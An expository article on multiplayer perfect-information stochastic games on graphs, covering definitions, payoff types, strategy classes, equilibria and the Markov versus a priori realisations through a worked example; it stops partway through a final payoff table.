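# Multiplayer perfect-information stochastic games on graphs

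## The parts of the model and what counts as a play

A multiplayer perfect-information stochastic game is a mathematical model of interaction over time. A token moves along a directed graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Most points belong to a player, who picks the next arrow when the token is there. At the others, the arrow is picked at random with fixed probabilities. Play ends if the token reaches a point with no outgoing arrows; otherwise it continues forever. Each player receives a payoff that depends on the token's path. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) compares such a game to snakes and ladders in which all the players move a single token.

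The model belongs to game theory, though computer scientists now do much of the work on it. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) link computer scientists' interest in it to the checking and design of reactive systems, which are hardware or software that keep responding to their surroundings. The traditional approach treats the system and its environment as two players with opposite aims. A system with several components, each with its own aim, needs more players.

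Mathematicians call the points vertices and the arrows edges. Here is a small graph with five vertices:

| Vertex | Who picks the next edge | Where the edges lead |
|---|---|---|
| a | player 1 | b or s |
| b | player 2 | a or c |
| c | chance | a with probability 1/2, t with probability 1/2 |
| s | nobody | no way out |
| t | nobody | no way out |

The token starts at a. Player 1 can end the game at once by moving it to s. If player 1 moves it to b, player 2 can move it to c, where a coin toss either ends the game at t or sends the token back to a. If the token returns to a, player 1 faces the same choice again, but the history of play is longer. If player 1 always moves to b and player 2 always moves back to a, the game never ends.

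### The formal definition

Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, build an m-player game from these parts:

- a directed graph $(V, A)$, where $V$ is the set of vertices and $A$ the set of edges; the out-neighbours of a vertex $u$ are the vertices that one edge from $u$ leads to, $N^+(u) = \{v : (u,v) \in A\}$;
- the terminals $T = \{u : N^+(u) = \emptyset\}$, which are the vertices with no outgoing edge;
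- a partition of all the other vertices, $V \setminus T = V_0 \cup V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_m$, where $V_0$ holds the chance nodes and $V_i$ the vertices of player $i$;
- for each chance node $v$, a probability distribution $p_v$ over $N^+(v)$;
- an initial vertex $v_0$.

In the small graph, $V_0 = \{c\}$, $V_1 = \{a\}$, $V_2 = \{b\}$ and $T = \{s, t\}$. The distribution $p_c$ assigns probability 1/2 to each of $a$ and $t$, and the initial vertex is $a$. The game also needs a payoff function for each player. The graph is usually finite, although *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2010) also allows countably many vertices.

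Because the sets form a partition, every non-terminal vertex has exactly one owner. A player may own many vertices or none. If $V_i$ is empty, player $i$ still receives a payoff but never chooses a move.

Papers differ in how they represent chance. The games Dean Gillette studied in the 1950s have no separate chance nodes. Instead, each action a player can choose has its own probability distribution over the next position. One can translate this by placing a chance node behind each action. Anne Condon gave every chance node exactly two exits, each with probability 1/2, but these nodes can be combined to produce other probabilities. For example, to pick one of three exits with equal probability, one can toss two fair coins and assign an exit to each of three outcomes, going back to toss again on the fourth. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic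 mean-payoff games*, credit Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson with the general result that allowing arbitrary rational probabilities in Condon's games makes them no harder to solve, up to a polynomial factor in computing time.

A history is the finite path $v_0 v_1 \dots v_n$ that the token has travelled so far, where each step follows an edge. A play is a path that either ends in a terminal or is infinite. In the small graph, abcab is a history but not a play, because the token can still move from b. The path abct is a play, and so is the infinite path abababab…. There are uncountably many plays in this graph, because an infinite play has infinitely many rounds, and in each round the token can return to a either directly from b or through c.

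### What happens at a terminal

There are two conventions for what happens when a play reaches a terminal. In the first, the play stops. Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations*, define a play as a walk along the edges that is finite exactly when it ends in a terminal, and *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) distinguishes finite from infinite plays in the same way. In the second, the token stays at the terminal forever, so every play is infinite. Ummels gives each terminal a single edge back to itself. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026) does the same but usually omits these loops from its drawings, so a drawing alone may not show which convention a paper follows. Hansen and Sølvsten combine the two conventions. Their terminals have no outgoing edge, but the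 sequence of vertices repeats the last one forever.

The two conventions describe the same game. Extending abct to abcttt…, or removing the repeats to go back, matches each play of one version with exactly one play of the other. Players make no decisions at a terminal in either version, so they have the same strategies (rules for choosing edges) in both, and matching plays have the same probability when the players use the same strategies.

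Suppose that terminal t should give a player a payoff of 5. In the version with loops, one can put a reward of 5 on t and 0 on every other vertex, and define the payoff as the long-run average reward per step. If the token arrives at t after $n$ steps, the average over the first $K$ vertices is $5(K-n)/K$, which tends to 5 as $K$ grows, however large $n$ is. Gurvich and Miltersen use the same method to turn a game about reaching a terminal into a game about averages. They put a loop with reward 1 on the winning terminal, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching it. A sum of rewards would depend on the convention, because the 5 would count once if play stops at t and infinitely often if the token stays there.

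From here on, play stops at a terminal.

### What perfect information requires

The phrase "perfect information" stands for two conditions. One player moves at a time, and everyone has seen the whole history before moving.

The partition of the vertices ensures the first condition. In the wider class of concurrent games, all players choose actions simultaneously at every vertex, and the combination determines where the token goes. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* obtains the one-mover case by restricting all but one player at each vertex to a single action.

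Ummels uses matching pennies to show how much this matters. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match; otherwise player 2 wins. When both choose at once, neither can do better than guess. If player 1 must choose first and announce the choice, the game fits on a graph with one vertex for player 1, two for player 2 (one after heads, one after tails) and four terminals. Player 2 can then always win by picking the opposite side. This graph could represent the simultaneous version only if player 2 could not tell the two vertices apart, which the second condition forbids.

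The players see the path of the token. If player 1 tosses a private coin at a to decide between b and s, and the token moves to b, player 2 sees the move but learns nothing directly about how the coin was weighted. A player may also ignore the past and follow a rule that depends only on the current vertex.

A game with perfect information can include unpredictable chance events. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2011), in *Stochastic Mean Payoff Games*, name chess and backgammon as parlour games that such a model can describe. Chess needs no chance nodes, while backgammon needs one for every throw of the dice. Backgammon still has perfect information because both players have seen all the earlier throws and neither knows the next. Poker does not, because the cards are dealt by chance and some players see cards that others do not.

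### Ways of paying a play

Each player $i$ has a payoff function $u_i$ that assigns a number to each play. The general definition allows any bounded, Borel measurable function, which ensures that the payoff has an expected value. Most papers use a few standard types.

The simplest type pays only at terminals. Each terminal $t$ has a reward $r_i(t)$ for player $i$, and

$$u_i(\text{play}) = \begin{cases} r_i(t) & \text{if the play ends in } t,\\ 0 & \text{if the play is infinite.}\end{cases}$$

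These are terminal-reward games, also known as recursive games. Setting the payoff for infinite play to 0 loses no generality. Gurvich and Naumova treat all infinite plays as one extra outcome, which a player may rank above, below or between the terminals. Subtracting player $i$'s payoff for infinite play from all of that player's payoffs makes infinite play pay 0 without changing how the player compares any two options. A positive reward then marks a terminal that the player prefers to infinite play, and a negative reward marks one that the player likes less. Many theorems apply only to games with non-negative rewards because no player in those games has anything to gain from infinite play.

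In a mean-payoff game the rewards $r_i(v)$ sit on all the vertices, and a player receives the long-run average along an infinite play $v_0 v_1 v_2 \dots$:

$$u_i(v_0 v_1 v_2 \dots) = \liminf_{K \to \infty} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} r_i(v_k).$$

If the token alternates forever between a vertex worth 0 and a vertex worth 1, the average is 1/2, even if a million other steps came first. The definition uses the lower limit (lim inf) because the averages may not converge. For example, if the rewards come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternating between all ones and all zeros and starting with ones, the running average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, and the lower limit is 1/3. A definition with the upper limit, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* adopts, would give 2/3 for the same play. Boros and colleagues put the rewards on edges instead of vertices.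 Their version can be converted by inserting a new vertex with one exit into each edge, giving it twice the edge's reward, and giving the old vertices 0. The path's length and total reward both double, so the average stays the same.

The remaining type declares some plays won and the rest lost. The set of plays that a player wants is the player's objective, and the payoff is 1 for a play in the set and 0 otherwise. For a set $S$ of vertices, the two basic objectives are

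$$\text{Reach}(S) = \{v_0 v_1 \dots : v_k \in S \text{ for some } k\}, \qquad \text{Safe}(S) = \{v_0 v_1 \dots : v_k \in S \text{ for all } k\}.$$

With two opposed players, one who wants to reach $S$ faces one who wants to stay outside it. With several players the objectives can overlap in any way, and a single play may satisfy everybody or nobody. Objectives about the long run are common as well. A Büchi objective requires the token to visit $S$ infinitely often. A parity objective numbers the vertices and requires that the smallest number to occur infinitely often be even. (Number the vertices of $S$ with 0 and all others with 1, and the parity objective becomes the Büchi objective.)

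If the vertices to reach are all terminals, the objective is equivalent to terminal rewards of 1 for those terminals and 0 for the others. An objective of avoiding certain terminals can also be expressed as terminal rewards. An infinite play counts as a win under this objective, so subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the bad terminals a reward of −1 and every other outcome a payoff of 0.

With two opposed players, one can turn a target in the middle of the graph into a terminal, since the game is decided once the token gets there. With more players, the token may reach player 1's target and still have to move on to player 2's. A conversion to terminal rewards then has to record which players have already won, and the obvious way is to copy the graph for every possible set of winners, which makes $2^m$ copies. Ummels believes that every conversion takes exponential time, and has some evidence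 for it. In a game without chance nodes, one can decide in polynomial time whether some play satisfies all the players if their targets are terminals. For arbitrary targets the same question is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

### Replacing a fraction by a coin toss

If a game may have chance nodes, terminals with payoffs of only 0 or 1 are enough to represent any payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose a terminal gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 and player 2 a payoff of 3/4. We can replace it with a chance node that leads to three new terminals. The first has probability 1/2 and gives both players 1, the second has probability 1/4 and gives 1 to player 2 only, and the third has probability 1/4 and gives both players 0. The expected payoffs are still 1/2 for player 1 and 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 for player 2.

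The recipe works for any number of players. If they are numbered in order of payoff, so that $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_m$, then everyone wins with probability $r_1$, everyone except player 1 with probability $r_2 - r_1$, everyone except players 1 and 2 with probability $r_3 - r_2$, and so on, and nobody wins with probability $1 - r_m$. Player $i$ therefore wins with probability $r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) + \dots + (r_i - r_{i-1}) = r_i$. Nobody makes a decision after the new chance node, so any given strategies yield the same expected payoffs in both games. Ummels concludes that fractional payoffs add no power to the model and treats them as shorthand.

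To handle negative rewards, Hansen and Sølvsten scale all rewards into the range from −1 to 1 and use terminals with reward −1, 0 or 1. Adding a constant to the terminal rewards to make them nonnegative would change the game, because infinite play would still give 0 and the players' preferences between stopping and continuing would shift.

The replacement adds a chance node, even to a game that had none, and assumes that players care only about expected payoff. Brice, who also studies risk-seeking and risk-averse players, gives the example of a sure gain of €1 against a lottery that loses €100 with probability 99/100 and wins €10,000 with probability 1/100. Both have an expected value of €1, but Brice would take the sure euro. For a player with such preferences, a certain payoff of 1/2 is not equivalent to an even chance of 1.

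### Familiar models as special cases

A game with no players has only chance nodes and terminals. It is a Markov chain, in which the token moves with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current vertex. A game with one player is a Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957 and which operations researchers use for planning under uncertainty. In a game with more players, fixing every player's strategy also gives a Markov chain. Fixing the strategies of all players but one gives a Markov decision process, and solving it shows the best the remaining player can achieve against those strategies. If the fixed strategies depend only on the current vertex, the resulting chain or decision process has the same vertices as the game. If they depend on the past, its vertices are in general whole histories, of which there may be infinitely many.

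A game with no chance nodes is called deterministic, even though its players may choose their moves at random.

If the graph has no cycle, the game can be solved from the end by backward induction. Suppose the two edges that led back to a in the small graph above lead instead to a new terminal r. Terminal s gives 1 to each player, r gives 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and t gives 4 to player 1 and 6 to player 2. The chance node c leads only to terminals, so its value is the average of theirs, which is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for player 1 and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 for player 2. At b, player 2 compares 4.5 at c with 3 at r and moves to c. At a, player 1 compares 1 at s with 2 at b and moves to b. The method visits each vertex once, and no player has a reason to randomise. A player who is indifferent between two edges may take either, though the choice can greatly affect the others. Harold Kuhn proved in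 1950 that the method yields an equilibrium, a stable set of strategies, in every finite game of perfect information in the form of a tree. Hansen and Sølvsten note that it works on any graph without cycles if payoffs depend only on the terminal.

The method cannot start in the original graph, because the worth of c depends on that of a, the worth of a on that of b, and the worth of b on that of c. Much of the theory of these games deals with what can fail, and what can still hold, when the dependence is circular.

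A tree is a graph in which only one path leads to each vertex. Games on trees are exactly the classical extensive-form games with perfect information. The redirected graph above is not a tree, because the token can reach r from b or from c, but drawing r twice makes it one. In larger graphs, this copying can make the tree much larger than the original graph. For example, in a row of $n$ diamonds, the token goes left or right at each diamond, and both ways meet again before the next choice. This graph has $3n + 1$ vertices, but the tree has $2^n$ copies of the last vertex, one for each route. Copying is still useful when payoffs depend on the route as well as the terminal, because in a tree the terminal determines the route.

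The same copying turns a graph with a cycle into an infinite tree. The vertices of the tree are the histories of the game, and an edge leads from each history to every history that is one step longer. For the small graph, the tree begins at a and branches to as and ab. From ab it branches to aba and abc, from aba to abas and abab, from abc to abct and abca, and so on. The branches that start at aba and abca look like the whole tree, since the token is back at a. The graph's five vertices and six edges describe an infinite tree with only a few different shapes of branch. If payoffs depend only on terminals, these branches are also identical as games. If a player has a target in the middle of the graph, they may differ as games, since the player may have reached the target before one branch starts but not before the other.

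Compressing the game tree into a graph makes it possible to use a computer to analyze games that never end. It also defines what it means for the same situation to occur twice, which a tree alone does not.

### Origins and names

Shapley started the subject with *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players with opposite interests chose their actions simultaneously, and at every step there was some chance that the game would stop, so it ended with probability 1. Gillette (1958), in *Stochastic Games with Zero Stop Probabilities*, removed the chance of stopping and used the long-run average as the payoff. (Later papers usually date this work to 1957.) Gillette also considered games with perfect information, where each position belongs to one player. Gillette's proof had an error,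 which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman repaired in 1969. In the same volume as Gillette, Hugh Everett introduced recursive games, which give a payoff only when they stop. Everett's players moved simultaneously, and later authors used the same name for the turn-taking version.

Condon introduced the model to the theory of computation in 1992, with two players and a single special terminal that one player tries to reach and the other tries to avoid. *Perfect information stochastic games and related classes* (1997) treats n players with long-run average payoffs. In the 2000s, Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues, and then Ummels and Wojtczak, developed the multiplayer form of Condon's game.

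Gurvich and Miltersen remark that various research communities have rediscovered variants of these games many times, and the names bear this out:

| Name | Players | What pays |
|---|---|---|
| turn-based stochastic game | two or more | any of the types above |
| Gillette game, stochastic mean-payoff game | two, opposed | long-run average |
| BWR game (black, white and random vertices) | two, opposed | long-run average; the graph has no terminals |
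| simple stochastic game, Condon game | two, opposed | reaching one terminal |
| simple stochastic multiplayer game (SSMG) | any number | reaching a terminal in the player's own set |
| graphical game with positions of chance | any number | each terminal, and infinite play as one further outcome |
| recursive game, terminal-reward game | any number | terminals; zero for infinite play |

Some of these names are used differently in different papers. Brice uses "simple stochastic game" for games with any number of players and arbitrary terminal rewards, while Condon's games had two players and one prize. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* gives "switching-control game" as another name for a turn-based game and dates the first studies to the 1980s and 1990s, some decades after Gillette. Other authors use "switching control" for a wider class, in which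 both players act at every position and both may affect the rewards, but only one influences the next position.

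## A game with one coin and one loop, worked from strategies to payoffs

A graph with owners, probabilities and payoffs leaves open how the players choose their moves. The following game is small enough to work out in full, from strategies to payoffs and equilibria. It reuses the letters of the first graph, but the edges are different:

| Vertex | Who picks the next edge | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
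| a | player 1 | to s or to c |
| c | chance | to a with probability 1/2, to b with probability 1/2 |
| b | player 2 | to t or back to a |
| s | nobody | play stops; player 1 gets 1, player 2 gets 0 |
| t | nobody | play stops; player 1 gets 3, player 2 gets 1 |

The token starts at a, where player 1 can take a sure payoff of 1 or move to c and try for a payoff of 3 at t. The token reaches t only if the coin at c lands in player 1's favor and player 2 moves to t from b. Otherwise it returns to a. If play goes on forever, both players get 0.

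### What a strategy may depend on

A strategy for player $i$ is a function $\sigma_i$ that maps each history ending at one of the player's vertices to a probability distribution over the edges leaving that vertex. Player 1's strategy must give a distribution for each of the histories a, aca, acba, acaca and so on. After $n$ returns to a there are $2^n$ possible histories, because each return came either directly from c or through b. A general strategy is therefore an infinite list of probabilities.

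The list even covers histories that the strategy rules out. If player 1 plans to stop at once, the strategy must still specify what player 1 would do after aca. That part of the plan never affects what happens, but it matters for the definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium below.

Simpler kinds of strategy restrict what the choice may depend on:

| Kind | The choice may depend on | Example for player 1 |
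|---|---|---|
| general | the whole history | stop as soon as the token has come back directly from c more often than through b |
| finite-memory | the current vertex and a summary of the past with finitely many values | go to c on the first two visits to a, stop on the third |
| stationary | the current vertex only | go to c with probability 1/2 at every visit |
| positional | the current vertex only, without randomness | always go to c |

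The general strategy in the table must track a difference that can grow without limit, so no finite summary is enough. The finite-memory strategy only has to count to three. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, describe finite-memory strategies as Mealy machines, which have a finite set of memory states, a rule that picks the next edge based on the memory state and the current vertex, and a rule that updates the memory state after every step. A stationary strategy is a machine with a single memory state.

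In this game a stationary strategy is one number. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 goes to c from a, and $q$ the probability that player 2 goes to t from b. Each player has two positional strategies, one with that player's probability equal to 0 and one with it equal to 1.

A player can also randomise by drawing a complete pure strategy (one without randomness) before the game and following it to the end. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and they call a strategy that draws at each step a behavioural strategy. By Kuhn's theorem, if a player never forgets what they have seen and done, each of their strategies of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind, which gives the same probabilities over plays whatever the other players do. Every player in a game of perfect information meets this condition.

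When $p = 1/2$, player 1 can get the same effect by drawing a number $n$ in advance, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2 and so on, and then going to c exactly $n$ times before stopping. If player 1 has not stopped yet, the probability of stopping at the next visit is still 1/2.

This lottery must run over infinitely many pure strategies. Along the history acacac…, the probability that player 1 continues $n$ times must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but a lottery over finitely many pure strategies can produce only finitely many different values. Main and Randour show that Kuhn's theorem therefore fails for finite-memory strategies. Machines that randomise only their starting memory state can do less than machines that randomise their moves. Machines that randomise both give a still larger class of strategies. Machines that randomise only their memory updates form a class that neither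 contains that larger class nor lies inside it.

### From finite histories to infinite plays

Once both players have settled on strategies, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For acacbt, with stationary strategies, it is

$$p \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot p \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot q = \frac{p^2 q}{4}.$$

At $p = q = 1/2$ this comes to 1/32.

The same product does not work for infinite plays. Suppose $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so that the token never reaches a terminal. Each infinite play then corresponds to one infinite sequence of coin tosses, which has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdots = 0$. Some infinite play is certain to occur, but there are uncountably many of them, and summing their zero probabilities does not give 1.

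The way round this is to assign probabilities to sets of plays. The cylinder set of a history is the set of all plays that begin with it, and its probability is the product

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Cyl}(v_0 v_1 \dots v_n)\big) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \pi(v_{k+1} \mid v_0 \dots v_k),$$

where each factor $\pi$ comes from the strategy of the player who owns $v_k$, or from the fixed distribution if $v_k$ is a chance node. These numbers fit together. The history aca has probability $p/2$. Every play that begins with aca continues as either acas or acac, which have probabilities $p(1-p)/2$ and $p^2/2$, and these add up to $p/2$.

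Carathéodory's extension theorem implies that exactly one probability measure on the Borel sets of plays agrees with the given values on the cylinder sets. The Borel sets are all the sets that one can build from cylinder sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Ummels defines the probabilities of plays in this way, as do Hansen and Sølvsten.

The Borel sets include the events that matter for payoffs. The event "the play ends at t" is a countable union of cylinder sets, one for each history that ends at t. The event "the play is infinite" is the complement of the event "the play ends at s or t". With $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ it has probability 1, although each play in it has probability 0. The event "the token visits b infinitely often" is the intersection, over all $n$, of the events "the token visits b at least $n$ times", each of which is a countable union of cylinder sets.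 By the uniqueness part of the theorem, the probabilities of finite histories determine the probability of every such event, including events that no finite history can confirm.

### The probability of each ending

A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoff over all plays, weighted by this measure. When nonzero payoffs occur only at terminals, this average reduces to a sum over terminals, so we only need the probability of reaching each one.

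Let $x_v$ be the probability that the token reaches t when it starts from vertex $v$. One step of the game gives

$$x_a = p\,x_c, \qquad x_c = \tfrac12 x_a + \tfrac12 x_b, \qquad x_b = q + (1-q)\,x_a.$$

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives $2x_a = p\,x_a + pq + p(1-q)\,x_a$. Collecting the terms with $x_a$ gives

$$P(t) = x_a = \frac{pq}{2 - 2p + pq}, \qquad P(s) = \frac{2 - 2p}{2 - 2p + pq}.$$

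On each trip from a, the token goes to s with probability $1-p$, reaches t with probability $pq/2$, and otherwise returns to a. These probabilities are the same on every trip, so the probabilities of ending at s and t stay in the ratio $(1-p) : pq/2$ however long the game lasts, which is why the fractions have this form.

At $p = q = 1/2$, the formulas give $P(t) = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ and $P(s) = 0.8$. Player 1's expected payoff is $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 3 = 1.4$ and player 2's is 0.2.

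The denominator is zero only when $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. In that case the three equations reduce to $x_a = x_b = x_c$, which every number satisfies. The true probability is 0, since no path that the players allow leads to t. Ummels gives the general rule that the probabilities of reaching a target are the smallest solution of such equations with values between 0 and 1. In a finite graph, one can also first set $x_v = 0$ at every vertex from which the token cannot reach the target, and the remaining equations then have only one solution.

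### Best responses

If player 2 uses a fixed $q$, player 1 faces a Markov decision process in which b is one more chance node. A best response is a strategy that maximises player 1's expected payoff in this process.

Let $V$ be the most that player 1 can get from a. Stopping gives 1. Going to c gives $V$ again if the token returns and 3 if it reaches t. So

$$V = \max\Big(1,\ \tfrac12 V + \tfrac12\big(3q + (1-q)V\big)\Big).$$

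If $q$ is above 0, the only solution is $V = 3$, and player 1 achieves it by never stopping. This holds even at $q = 1/100$, when reaching t takes 200 trips on average, because a late payoff is worth as much as an early one. If $q = 0$, the equation becomes $V = \max(1, V)$, which every number from 1 upwards satisfies. The smallest solution, 1, is again the right one. Player 1 gets it by stopping at once or by using any $p$ below 1, since the token then eventually reaches s, but $p = 1$ gives a payoff of 0.

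Player 2 risks player 1 stopping if the token goes back to $a$. The best response for player 2 is therefore $q = 1$ whenever $0 < p < 1$. Against $p = 1/2$, switching from $q = 1/2$ to $q = 1$ raises player 2's payoff from 0.2 to 1/3.

In both cases, at least one best response is positional. Gurvich and Naumova restate this as a general result for games of this kind, which follows from the theory of Markov decision processes. If all the other players use stationary strategies, the remaining player has a single positional strategy that is a best response from every starting vertex, and linear programming can find it.

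To check whether a player can gain by changing strategy, it is also enough to consider pure (non-random) strategies, whatever kind of strategy the other players use. This appears to follow from Kuhn's theorem, by which a randomised strategy is equivalent to a lottery over pure strategies. Its payoff is the average of the payoffs of those pure strategies, so at least one of them does at least as well.

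The case $p = q = 1/2$ shows this in numbers. Each trip to c misses t with probability 3/4, so the pure strategy "go to c $n$ times, then stop" pays player 1

$$3\left(1 - (3/4)^n\right) + (3/4)^n = 3 - 2\,(3/4)^n,$$

which is 1 for $n = 0$, 1.5 for $n = 1$ and 1.875 for $n = 2$. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the average is 1.4, the same figure as before. Every pure strategy with $n \ge 1$ does better than that.

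The proof in Ummels differs slightly because, with more general payoffs, a best response may not exist. In one of the book's examples, a single player wins with probability $1 - 1/2^n$ by going round a loop $n$ times before leaving, and loses by never leaving, so another round always improves on any plan to leave. Ummels therefore supposes that some change of strategy gains $\varepsilon$, and chooses a pure strategy whose payoff is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the supremum of the possible payoffs, which still gains at least $\varepsilon/2$.

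### Two Nash equilibria, one of them subgame-perfect

Write $U_i(\sigma)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when the players use the strategies $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m)$. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the others:

$$U_i(\sigma) \ \ge\ U_i(\sigma_1, \dots, \tau_i, \dots, \sigma_m) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } \tau_i,$$

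where $\tau_i$ takes the place of $\sigma_i$ and nothing else changes.

If player 1 always continues and player 2 always goes to t, the payoffs are (3, 1). Both players get their highest possible payoff, so neither can gain by deviating. The same is true for $p = 1$ with any $q$ above 0, since the token still reaches t with probability 1.

Now suppose that player 1 always stops at s and player 2 would always return to a. The payoffs are (1, 0), and these strategies also form a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 cannot gain by continuing, because the token would never reach t. Player 2 cannot gain either, because the token never reaches b. Both players would prefer (3, 1), but neither can obtain it by changing only their own strategy.

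No other pair of stationary strategies is an equilibrium. If $0 < p < 1$, player 2's only best response is $q = 1$, and player 1 should then switch to $p = 1$. If $p = 0$ and $q > 0$, player 1 should continue. If $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the payoffs are (0, 0), and player 1 should stop.

The equilibrium at (1, 0) depends on what player 2 would do at b, a vertex that the token never reaches. If the token did reach b, after the history acb, player 2 would get 0 by returning it to a, where player 1 stops, and 1 by moving it to t. Player 2 would therefore have no reason to return it. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter definition that excludes such equilibria. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the parts of the strategies that apply from then on form a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. This includes histories that the strategies never produce, such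 as acb, where the condition fails here.

Ummels illustrates the same point without a coin. Two players move one after the other, and each can go right or down. Both win if both go right, and both lose otherwise. If both plan to go down, neither can gain by changing their plan alone, although the second player would go right if the first player did.

In the game with the coin, the strategies of always continuing and always going to t form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After any history in which play has not ended, the token is at a, b or c, and from each it reaches t with probability 1. Checking these three vertices covers infinitely many histories because the strategies are stationary and the payoffs depend only on how the play ends.

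Gurvich and Naumova consider only stationary strategies, and call them a uniform equilibrium if they form a Nash equilibrium from every starting vertex. In their view, the word "subgame" loses its meaning on a graph with cycles, where play can return to a position it has already left.

The paper also shows how to turn the stricter condition into the ordinary one by adding a chance node at the start that moves to each non-terminal vertex with positive probability. If players use stationary strategies, the uniform equilibria of the old game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the new one. For instance, if the new node leads to a, b and c with probability 1/3 each, the pair $p = 0$, $q = 0$ is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because a third of plays begin at b and player 2 gains by going to t.

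### A new draw at every visit, or one draw for the whole play

So far, $p = 1/2$ has meant that player 1 tosses a new coin each time the token comes to a. Gurvich and Naumova call this usual reading the Markov realisation, because it produces a Markov chain. They compare it with the a priori realisation, which Boros, Gurvich and Yamangil (2013) introduced in *Chess-Like Games May Have No Uniform Nash Equilibria Even in Mixed Strategies*. In the a priori realisation, one outgoing edge is drawn at random at every vertex, including chance nodes, before play begins. The token then follows these edges, so once it returns to a vertex, it repeats the same cycle forever.

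For the game with the coin, there are four cases:

| Edges drawn in advance | Probability | At p = q = 1/2 | How the play goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to s | $1-p$ | 0.5 | ends at s |
| a to c, c to a | $p/2$ | 0.25 | never ends |
| a to c, c to b, b to t | $pq/2$ | 0.125 | ends at t |
| a to c, c to b, b to a | $p(1-q)/2$ | 0.125 | never ends |

At $p = q = 1/2$, the token therefore reaches s with probability 0.5 and t with probability 0.125, and play never ends with probability 0.375. Under fresh draws, the same values of $p$ and $q$ gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The expected payoffs fall from (1.4, 0.2) under fresh draws to (0.875, 0.125).

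The two readings give different payoffs even when neither player randomises. With $p = q = 1$, fresh draws take the token to $t$ with probability 1, and the payoffs are (3, 1). Under the a priori reading, the coin at $c$ is tossed only once. With probability 1/2 it sends the token back to $a$, and the token then moves between $a$ and $c$ forever, so the payoffs are (1.5, 0.5).

This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem, by which drawing a strategy in advance makes no difference, because the theorem allows a lottery over all pure strategies, including "go to c twice, then stop". The a priori reading allows only positional strategies, so a player who has drawn "go to c" must go there at every visit. It also fixes the chance nodes, which Kuhn's theorem does not change.

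### The jump in payoffs

Under fresh draws, payoffs can change abruptly. If player 1 always continues, so $p = 1$, the payoffs are (3, 1) for every $q$ above 0, however small. While $q$ stays positive, lowering it only lengthens the wait, which averages $2/q$ trips. At $q = 0$ the wait never ends and the payoffs drop to (0, 0).

Near this point, small changes in $p$ matter just as much:

| p | q | Payoffs with fresh draws | Payoffs with one draw |
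|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | (3, 1) | (0.0015, 0.0005) |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | (1.67, 0.33) | (0.0025, 0.0005) |
| 0.999 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.001, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The cause is the probability of endless play. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2016) explain in *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* that under fresh draws, a cycle can repeat forever with positive probability only if every move along it has probability 1. If a player has any positive probability of leaving the cycle at each visit, the token will eventually leave. Under the a priori reading, a cycle has positive probability whenever each of its moves does, and its probability changes gradually with those of the moves.

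The jump also depends on payoffs not shrinking with delay. Suppose we multiply each payoff by a discount factor of 0.99 for every step taken to reach it. At $p = 1$ and $q = 0.001$, the payoffs are then about (0.06, 0.02) instead of (3, 1), and they shrink smoothly to 0 as $q$ goes to 0. Ummels cites a 1964 theorem by Fink that games with discounted payoffs always have a stationary Nash equilibrium.

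Without discounting, the jump blocks the best-known argument for the existence of equilibria. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The standard proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which needs payoffs that vary continuously with the probabilities. Continuity ensures that a limit of best responses is itself a best response. Here $p = 1$ is player 1's best response to every $q$ above 0, but at $q = 0$ it is the worst response, because it gives a payoff of 0 while any other $p$ gives 1.

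Gurvich and Naumova note that some later theorems extend Nash's result to discontinuous payoffs, but that none covers fresh draws on a graph with cycles. A game with such a jump can still have an equilibrium, and the game with the coin has several. But existence needs a different proof, and some games have no equilibrium in stationary strategies. In those games, threats based on the history of play can restore a Nash equilibrium.

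### What each reading offers

With one draw for the whole play, player 1's expected payoff is $1 - p + \tfrac32 pq$ and player 2's is $\tfrac12 pq$. Both are continuous, and each is linear in the player's own probability. The game amounts to a table with two rows and two columns:

| | Player 2 draws "to t" | Player 2 draws "to a" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 draws "to c" | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
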